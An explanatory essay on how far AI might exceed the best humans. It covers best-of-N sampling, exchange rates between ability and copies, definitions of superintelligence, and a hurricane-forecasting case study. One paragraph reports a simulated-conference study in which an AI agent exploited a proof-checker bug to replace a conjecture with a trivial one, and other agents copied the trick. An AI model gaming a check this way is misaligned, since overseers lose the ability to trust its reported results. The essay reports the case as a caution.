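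Having a scoring program choose from 1,000 attempts per problem raised OpenAI o1's AIME score from 11.1 to 13.9 out of 15, but o1 still missed some problems. If each attempt at those problems had an independent 1% chance of being correct, 1,000 attempts would almost certainly have included a correct answer. So either o1's chance was far below 1%, or the scoring program failed to pick the right answer.

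Many tasks have better and worse results instead of a simple success or failure. Suppose the quality of an expert's attempts follows a bell curve. The best of N independent attempts will then exceed the average one by this much:

| Number of attempts | Expected lead of the best attempt |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 SDs |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1 million | 4.9 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 |

Making 10,000 times as many attempts, a million instead of 100, only about doubles the best attempt's lead over the expert's typical attempt. We would need about two million copies of the expert to match a system whose typical attempt is 5 standard deviations above the expert's. These standard deviations measure how much one expert's attempts vary, which may be much less than the differences between experts.

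Shared errors reduce the lead further. If half of the variance in quality comes from something all the copies share, such as a mistaken assumption, the best of a million attempts is only 3.4 SDs above average. Somebody also has to recognise the best attempt, because without a way to verify them, choosing among a million attempts is no better than making one. Bostrom says that collective intelligence excels where people can pursue the parts of a problem in parallel and verify the solutions independently.

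### Converting ability into extra researchers

Forecasters who model AI research often need a single figure for the total research effort, so they need an exchange rate between better researchers and more of them. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, models what would happen after AI took over all the research at an AI company. With the paper's median assumptions, and everything else held constant, the pace of progress in AI software is proportional to:

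(number of copies)^0.3 × (speed of each copy)^0.5

Doubling the researchers' speed doesn't double the pace of research, because experiments also require computing power, which the model holds constant. The exponent for copies is lower still (0.6 × 0.5), because adding more people working at the same time has diminishing returns.

In the paper's main scenario, AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour. By the formula, the effect of 900 times as much labour depends heavily on the form it takes:

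| What replaces each researcher | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 900 copies at human speed | 7.7 times as fast |
| 30 copies at 30 times human speed | 15 times |
| 1 copy at 900 times human speed | 30 times |

About 290 copies at human speed would have the same effect as one copy running 30 times as fast. These results are only as reliable as the exponents, and one reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* saw no justification for the estimate of diminishing returns to parallel labour. Forethought says that guesswork significantly influences its results. After comparing the formula with surveys and other estimates, it settled on a median speed-up of 8 times for the main scenario, rather than 15.

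The model also has to account for researchers becoming more able. One of its authors explained the method with an example. Suppose that raising researchers' ability by one SD is as useful as having three times as many of them, and that either change makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If progress grows in proportion to the number of researchers raised to a power x, then 3^x = 1.5, so x = ln(1.5)/ln(3), or about 0.37. That is a little higher than the 0.3 in the formula. The author then assumes that each further SD has the same effect:

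| Gain in ability | Pace of progress | Equivalent number of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 1.5 times as fast | 3 times as many |
| 2 SDs | 2.3 times | 9 times |
| 5 SDs | 7.6 times | 243 times |
| 10 SDs | 58 times | 59,000 times |

By this exchange rate, 243 average researchers are worth one researcher who is 5 SDs better. By the best-of-N calculation, we would have to draw about two million people from a bell curve to expect one of them to be 5 SDs above average. The lower figure applies when everyone's contributions add up, as when hundreds of people each make a program slightly faster, and the higher one applies when only the best person's idea counts. Research includes both kinds of work, so no single exchange rate can be right for all of it.

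The author doesn't take the conversion literally. If a super-genius could make progress ten times as fast as an average researcher, the exponent of 0.37 implies that about 500 average researchers could match them, but the author thinks that in reality perhaps no number could. The model unrealistically assumes that greater ability can be replaced by extra copies and that extra copies keep helping without limit. The author hopes that these two errors roughly cancel out, which they will if each standard deviation of ability keeps speeding up research by the same factor, even above the human range.

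The number of copies that would match a more capable system is uncertain even within that range. Forethought estimates that doubling the efficiency of training is as useful as having four times as many copies, partly because the resulting model is more capable and partly because it takes less compute to run. A tenfold gain in efficiency is then equivalent to 100 times as many copies, which makes progress about 4 times as fast (100^0.3). The author's check, which used a survey of AI researchers and Redwood Research's figure of 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase, gave progress only 2.2 times as fast. By the same formula, that speed-up is equivalent to about 14 times as many copies. So two estimates of the speed-up that differ by less than a factor of two imply numbers of copies that differ by a factor of seven.

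### When is 20,000 times 50 a million?

Redwood Research guesses that when AI can first do all of an AI company's research, the company will be able to run 20,000 instances. Each would be about as good as the world's tenth-best AI researcher and 50 times as fast. Multiplying the number of instances by their speed gives the equivalent of a million researchers.

To reach the factor of 50, Redwood Research allows a factor of 3 for working all hours without getting tired, 5 for thinking faster, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for adjusting how much computing power to use or handing work to a cheaper, faster model. Multiplied together, these make 60, which it rounds down. An instance working alone wouldn't gain from coordination, so its factor is closer to 30.

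Even if we accept the full 50, whether the instances are equivalent to a million people depends on the task:

| Task | A million people | 20,000 instances, each 50 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| A million separate one-day jobs | 1 day | 1 day |
| Ten years of work in which each step depends on the last | 10 years | About 10 weeks |
| An experiment that takes a year to give a result | 1 year | 1 year |

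Multiplying speed by the number of instances gives the right answer for the first task. On the second, only one of the 20,000 instances has anything to do, but it still finishes long before any person could, while a million people would be no faster than one. Redwood Research allows for this by describing its system as a million researchers who can merge in groups of 50 into one person who thinks 50 times as fast. On the third task, neither greater speed nor more instances would help.

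Most projects combine all three kinds of work. If a project takes 10,000 person-years and its longest chain of dependent steps takes five years, a million people still need at least five years. The AI system could finish in about six weeks if it never had to wait for anything outside the computer. Forethought's exponents imply a smaller advantage for research as a whole, where the 20,000 fast instances would make progress about 2.2 times as fast as a million people.

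Redwood Research's later figures are harder to interpret. For each tenfold increase in effective compute, it assumes 3 times as many copies and 1.25 times the speed, as well as the gain in ability. After six such increases, the company could run about 20 million instances at 200 times human speed, equivalent to 4 billion workers at human speed. Each would also be about 6 SDs above the best human. If we count each SD as a threefold increase in the number of workers, the total rises to nearly 3 trillion. No group of people close to that size has ever worked on anything, so the number doesn't help us picture what the system could do.

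### Groups against individuals

There is little direct evidence on how many people it takes to match one much more capable person. *Superintelligence 5* mentions research on team size, city size and scientific collaboration, but says it is hard to find much of an answer to how a group's intelligence grows as people join.

The best-known contest is a 1999 chess game in which Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. He won after four months and 62 moves. By the Elo formula, an average player rated 1500 would score about one point in 2,400 games against someone with Kasparov's peak rating of 2851. The crowd kept the game close into the endgame, so it played far better than an average player would have. But strong young players advised the voters, who also had a day to think about each move, so it is unclear how much of the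 improvement came from the number of voters. Kasparov had an advantage too, because the crowd discussed its plans on a public forum.

AI systems allow more controlled comparisons. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide up, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in a game, where each step constrains the next, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Adding agents tended to make results worse when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

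Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose members worked independently, compared with 4.4 in teams with a coordinator who checked results before combining them. Team members also have to compress what they know into messages, which loses some of the information, whereas a single agent remembers everything it has done.

Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent, so adding members left less for each of them. This is the right test for someone deciding how to use a fixed budget, but it doesn't show that a planner would do worse with a second expert's help if the planner kept all its own computing. Their statistical model also explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so the 45% threshold is a rough guide. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Each agent becomes more efficient as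 the first few are added, but in larger groups coordination takes more effort and the returns diminish.

The history of science provides a much larger but messier comparison. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances on four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. By the commenter's guess, the number of scientists rose about as much, which would mean that the extra scientists added nothing to the total. With an exponent of 0.37, there would have been 13 to 30 times as many advances. The commenter blames limited attention, since scientists can read only so many papers, however many their colleagues write.

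Other readers replied that earlier scientists had taken the easiest discoveries, and one doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. That doubt seems right. A list of great advances also has limited room, so it can't grow a thousandfold even if science does. The figures are a good reason not to assume that a thousand times as many researchers will make a thousand times as many important discoveries, but we can't work out the exponent from them.

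Human groups may be a poor guide to groups of AI copies. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that copies can directly share what they learn and that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of management. But human groups benefit from specialists who know different things. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much identical models can gain by working together, even if each starts with different instructions.

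### Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence

The same report defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) by comparison with a large group of experts. At a minimum, an ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level people who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. It must also finish at least about ten times as fast, and do both on virtually all tasks that matter to people. The report sets a far lower bar for AGI, roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks.

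Each part of the definition makes the standard clearer, but most parts also make it harder to test:

| Condition | What it adds | Difficulty in testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of experts | A group as large as a specialised research field or a big company | The cost of hiring them |
| Well coordinated | The best the group could do, even if its best individual does all the work | Real groups are never ideally organised |
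| Ten years on one problem | Time for a major research effort | Real fields divide their time among many problems |
| Technology and knowledge of 2010 | A fixed standard that doesn't rise as people get better tools | Experts can't forget what they have learned since |
| Ten times as fast | A requirement for speed as well as quality | Little, once there is a human time to compare with |
| Virtually all tasks | Generality | Someone has to choose the tasks |

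Without the limit to 2010 technology, the group could always match an ASI by building one and having it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues think ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one.

Nobody could run the full comparison, because employing 20,000 people for ten years to test one task would cost about $60 billion at $150 an hour, the rate METR uses for a researcher's time. The closest existing measurements are much smaller. The FrontierMath score used for the committee tier on the Rosetta Stone scale came from about 40 people working for four and a half hours.

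Historical records can sometimes replace an experiment in comparing an AI system with many experts. For more than two decades, computer scientists could neither prove nor disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. AI refuted it in October 2026, one of several recent results that Genewein and colleagues list. So AI achieved more on that problem than people ever had, but nobody had ever organised tens of thousands of computer scientists to spend a decade on it, and we don't know whether they would have failed. Human effort is better documented for problems that people solved between 2010 and 2020, but the solutions to those problems are probably in an AI model's training data.

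The condition about 2010 technology is also less clear than it looks. Chess programs were already stronger than the best human by then, so in chess an ASI would have to beat experts using computers. If the experts may also write new software, 20,000 of them could spend the ten years making a much better program for 2010 machines. Today's best program would easily beat experts playing without a computer, but it is much harder to say whether it would beat the program they wrote.

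A system could meet the definition without being a quality superintelligence. Redwood Research's 20,000 instances could do in about ten weeks what 20,000 experts would do in ten years, although none would be better than the best human. They would probably pass the test for AI research, and with enough additional skills could pass it for most other fields. Genewein and colleagues also find it hard to argue that millions or billions of much faster human-level systems would fall short of ASI, even if each was no more intelligent than a person.

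They also consider a stricter definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same with or without a large group of people helping it. They chose not to use it, partly because it might suggest that people had become unnecessary, when someone would still have to direct the system towards results that people want. But this definition would be easier to start testing. Researchers could give the system a problem with and without a team of ten experts, then increase the team to a hundred. If the experts improved the result, the system would fail. If they didn't, the system still might not meet the definition, because a larger group might improve the result.

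## Does progress slow down above the best human?

Estimates of how far AI will rise above the best human, whether measured in standard deviations or in copies of an expert, assume that AI keeps improving after reaching that level. Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year as they rose from beginner level to the level of the best human, and they kept improving by about 47 points a year over the next 14 years.

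Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind expect the same of AI in general. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they point out that AI has already surpassed people at chess, Go, the Japanese board game shogi and predicting the shapes of proteins, and that newer systems can do a growing range of tasks. They call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal", but they also looked for a principled argument that AI would stop improving at the level of the best human and found none.

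Many superhuman systems work very differently from people, so they may not share the best human's limits. A person has one brain and a few decades to practise, and software has neither limit. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at his level. But all these examples are tasks with clear results, such as a game's winner or a protein's shape, which a laboratory can measure, so they are weaker evidence about work that nobody can score.

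### Can a system surpass the people it learns from?

The best reason to expect a slowdown is that language models first learn by imitating human writing. A model that only imitated people would repeat their mistakes and have no examples of work better than the best human's. Examples also get scarcer as the level of skill rises, since there is far more ordinary writing than work by leading experts.

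A model trained to imitate people can surpass the best of them. It can learn from the writing of thousands of specialists, which no single person knows in full, and combining their answers can cancel out individual errors. But combining answers can't correct a mistake that most of the specialists share or supply an idea that none of them had.

Genewein and colleagues discuss a stronger version of this worry, which they call the abstraction barrier. It is the hypothesis that a system trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form new ones from raw data. They think a modern model whose training text contained only the science known before Newton would be very unlikely to work out general relativity without concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism.

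That is probably true, but no person of that time could have done it either. It took generations of scientists, with new instruments and experiments. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the next step, as Newton did. AI's recent solutions to open mathematical problems show that it can go beyond what people have written. They are weaker evidence that it can form new concepts, because people had posed the problems in terms already defined.

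Self-play avoids the imitation limit because the system generates its own examples, and the rules of the game determine which are good. DeepMind's first superhuman Go program learned from human games, but its successors learned only by playing themselves and still surpassed human experts. In AlphaZero, a neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search then looks ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. The network is trained to suggest that better move immediately, so the next search starts from a better network and finds even better moves. Self-play also means that the system always has an opponent at its own level.

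Developers do something similar with language models on problems whose answers a program can check. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of mathematical problem in one attempt out of 50. Training makes the reasoning behind the correct attempts more likely, and the model might then succeed in one attempt out of five and begin to solve slightly harder problems, without anyone showing it how. The check is essential, though. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained naively on their own output stop improving and can get worse.

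The check also has to be hard to fool. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, while some objected and tried to alert the organisers. Proof checkers are among the most reliable ways to check an answer, so a reward for giving convincing advice on economic policy would probably be much easier to exploit.

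Part of the imitation limit remains where results are hard to check. Developers can reward a model for answers that experts approve of, but this brings its judgement closer to theirs and doesn't reliably take it further. They can also wait to see how its advice turns out, but a result that takes ten years is little use for training. Skills learned on checkable problems may carry over to other work, although nobody knows how far. A slowdown near the level of the best human is therefore more likely in long-term planning than in mathematics or programming.

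### How much room does a task leave?

Even a system that can keep learning will stop improving if the task leaves nothing to improve.

| Type of task | Example | What sets the limit | Room above the best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved game | Draughts | Perfect play leads to a draw | Very little, in results |
| Unsolved game | Chess | A perfect strategy that nobody knows | Hundreds of rating points, perhaps many more |
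| Bounded score | Reading medical scans | 100% | Only the best human's mistakes |
| Forecast | A hurricane's track | Measurement errors that grow with time | Some extra days of warning |
| Open-ended work | Mathematics | No known limit | No known limit |

A draughts program might play perfectly and still barely outscore a top human player. Even before Schaeffer's team solved the game in 2007, the world champion had drawn six games with a strong program. Suppose a perfect program won 5 games out of 100 against a player of that standard and drew the rest. It would score 52.5%, a lead of only 17 Elo points. In chess, by contrast, the top program of 2020 was 676 points above Carlsen's record.

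Chess must have a ceiling too, but Genewein and colleagues say that even a superintelligence couldn't play provably perfect chess, because the search would be far too large. This may hardly matter in practice, since good shortcuts produce very strong play with far less computing power. Optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster, are often similar. A best solution exists, but often the only way to learn how good a low-compute approximation can be is to find one and run it.

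When a score has a maximum, a gain of a few points can matter a lot. If the best human reads 95% of scans correctly and an AI system reads 99% correctly, the AI leads by only four points but makes 40,000 fewer mistakes in a million scans. Mathematics has no maximum, since answers raise new questions, but progress can slow if the remaining problems get harder faster than AI improves.

### Hurricane forecasting

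Hurricane forecasting is a good test case because AI has recently passed the best human forecasters, and meteorologists have long tried to estimate how accurate forecasts can become. The human standard is the official forecast of the US National Hurricane Center, whose staff combine several computer models with their own judgement. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), Google DeepMind's model beat the official track forecasts at nearly every forecast range in the 2025 Atlantic season.

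The lead continued in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, through September 6, DeepMind's track forecasts were up to 30% better than the official forecasts five days ahead. The two were about equally good at forecasting storm strength.

These figures need some caution because they came mostly from Pacific storms and weaker Atlantic ones, as the Atlantic had no hurricane until October 7, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). DeepMind was still ahead in mid-October, when *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reported that DeepMind had predicted the time of Hurricane Isaias's landfall to within a few hours three days in advance.

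The official forecast isn't a purely human score either, because the Center's staff use AI models. They also give up some accuracy to keep the forecasts steady, because people plan evacuations around them. For Hurricane Lowell, DeepMind's model had smaller errors overall, but its predicted track jumped around while the official one shifted gradually. Part of the 30% therefore reflects the Center's preference for steady forecasts, not only its skill.

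Tropical cyclone track forecasts can't become perfect, because every forecast starts from an imperfect measurement of the present, and the errors grow over time. Landsea and Cangialosi (2018), in *Have We Reached the Limits of Predictability for Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasting?*, reported that the average three-day error in the Atlantic had fallen from about 300 nautical miles in 1990 to 100 in 2016. At that rate, the error would reach zero in 2029, which is impossible. They found that progress seemed to have slowed or stopped between 2012 and 2016, and suggested that the limit was near or had already been reached.

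The estimate of the limit assumes that track errors double about every 40 hours. If so, halving the initial errors gains 40 hours of warning, and cutting them by 30% gains about 21 hours (40 × log₂(1/0.7)). Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports a similar gain of about one day, though over earlier models instead of the official forecast. The new model's three-day forecasts were about as good as the earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that had previously taken roughly a decade.

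The same arithmetic explains why further gains are hard to achieve. To make a ten-day forecast as good as today's five-day one, the starting errors would have to be eight times smaller, and for an equally good 15-day forecast, 64 times smaller. If a system cut its starting errors by the same percentage every year, each year's improvement would therefore add only the same few hours of warning.

Landsea and Cangialosi's suspicion that forecasts had reached the limit now looks premature. They themselves noted that forecasters had already passed an earlier proposed limit of about 120 nautical miles at three days. In *On the Prospects for Improved Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, Zhou and Toth (2020) argued from similar data that forecasts could still improve. They estimated that, if investment and technical progress continued at the same pace, forecasts more than six days ahead would be as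 accurate in ten years as five-day forecasts were in 2017, and that forecasts more than eight days ahead would be in thirty. DeepMind's gain of about a day is roughly what they expected from a decade of work. But meteorologists still disagree about whether errors will approach a fixed minimum, according to *Anomalous Diffusion of Tropical Cyclones Observed in Huge Ensembles of Hindcasts* (2026).

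The limit for forecasting weather in general may be further away than the usual estimate of about two weeks, after which detailed forecasts are thought to lose their value. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of an AI weather model, GraphCast, for dates throughout 2020 to make its forecasts match the weather that followed. The adjusted forecasts were about as accurate at 15 days as ordinary ones at 5, and kept some skill for 33 days.

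Vonich and Hakim had to know how the weather turned out to make the adjustments. Some of the adjustments only compensated for GraphCast's own faults, since the same starting conditions reduced another model's errors by at most 21%. The study shows that some starting conditions would give much longer forecasts, but nobody knows whether forecasters could find them in time.

*Detecting chaos in hurricane intensity* (2021) notes that errors in forecasts of storm strength level off at four to five days ahead, but that it is unclear whether this reflects a limit in nature. A plateau can also come from a fixable fault. According to Local 10, the European weather centre's AI model badly underestimated how strong storms would get, and a simple correction cut its error to a third in tests on 2025 storms.

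For a few storms, even a highly skilled forecaster can't give one reliable track. In *Solving the puzzle of tropical cyclone track bifurcation*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,179 storms and found 61 whose predicted tracks clearly split into branches. All 61 were near a hidden boundary in the surrounding winds. Near Typhoon Khanun in 2023, simulated storms that started 50 kilometres apart on opposite sides of a boundary were about 1,000 kilometres apart five days later, some in China and others near Japan.

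The European centre's early forecasts all predicted that Typhoon Khanun would go to China, but it turned towards Japan. Zou and colleagues' method, using only data available at the time, identifies a possible track towards Japan three days before the centre's forecasts first included one. The method still put Khanun on the China side of the boundary between the two tracks, so it would have warned forecasters that the storm could turn towards Japan without predicting that it would. The best forecast in such a case gives a probability for each track, and it takes many storms to show that one system's probabilities are better than another's.

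### When something other than skill sets the pace

Suppose a city needs 48 hours to evacuate before a storm. Extending reliable warnings from 36 hours to 60 could save many lives, but extending them from 60 to 84 might save few more, even if the second improvement took much more skill. The city might then get more out of AI forecasts by improving its roads or persuading more residents to leave.

Research has similar bottlenecks. Suppose a project takes ten months, two for thinking and eight for waiting on experiments. A system that thinks 100 times as fast would finish in just over eight months, only about 1.25 times as fast overall. Genewein and colleagues point out that chemical reactions take time however clever the chemist is, and that there is a limit to how much AI can speed up the manufacture of better chips.

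They list seven frictions that could slow AI's progress from roughly human level to superintelligence, along with what might counter each:

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | High-quality training data runs short | Simulation, self-play and other generated data |
| Resources | Chips, energy and investment can't keep growing fast enough | Income from AI, and more efficient methods |
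| Neural networks fall short | Present methods can't reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | More numerous and more capable AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | AI can't form new concepts | Groups of systems, or learning by interaction |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can score general superhuman ability quickly enough | AI help with writing tests and giving feedback |
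| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits on AI | Economic and military competition |

The abstraction barrier, the evaluation problem, and the part of the data wall that concerns expert examples are closely tied to the human level. Resource shortages and harder research, however, could slow AI progress at any level. So if progress slowed just as AI passed the best humans, the timing alone wouldn't show that the human level was the cause.

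AI may overcome some of these frictions easily. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues roughly estimate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. The additional researchers would help only with the thinking, and they would still need experiments.

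### Finding another route

A more capable system may also find a way to avoid a bottleneck. In the ten-month project, if a system chose its experiments so well that it needed only a quarter as many, the waiting would fall from eight months to two. The project would then go about five times as fast, even though each experiment took as long as before.

Measuring a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years, and DeepMind's AlphaFold can often predict it without a new experiment. But DeepMind trained AlphaFold on shapes that biologists had spent decades measuring, so it could not have replaced those earlier experiments.

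Bottlenecks that experts consider fundamental can turn out to be limits of their methods. In weather forecasting, most experts thought that accurate predictions of storm strength needed very fine-grained data. But DeepMind's cyclone model works very well on a grid with 28-kilometre spacing, which the company describes as 100 times coarser than traditional models, and scientists don't yet fully understand why.

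DeepMind's model and Zou and colleagues' method both extract more information from measurements forecasters already have. This can work only while there is more to extract. Landsea and Cangialosi put the average error in locating an Atlantic storm's centre at about 9 nautical miles (17 kilometres), with no sign of improvement in 15 years. If a storm is 10 kilometres from one of the hidden boundaries, even a perfect analysis of those measurements may not reveal which side it is on. A superhuman system could design better instruments, but someone would still have to build them and get them to the storm.
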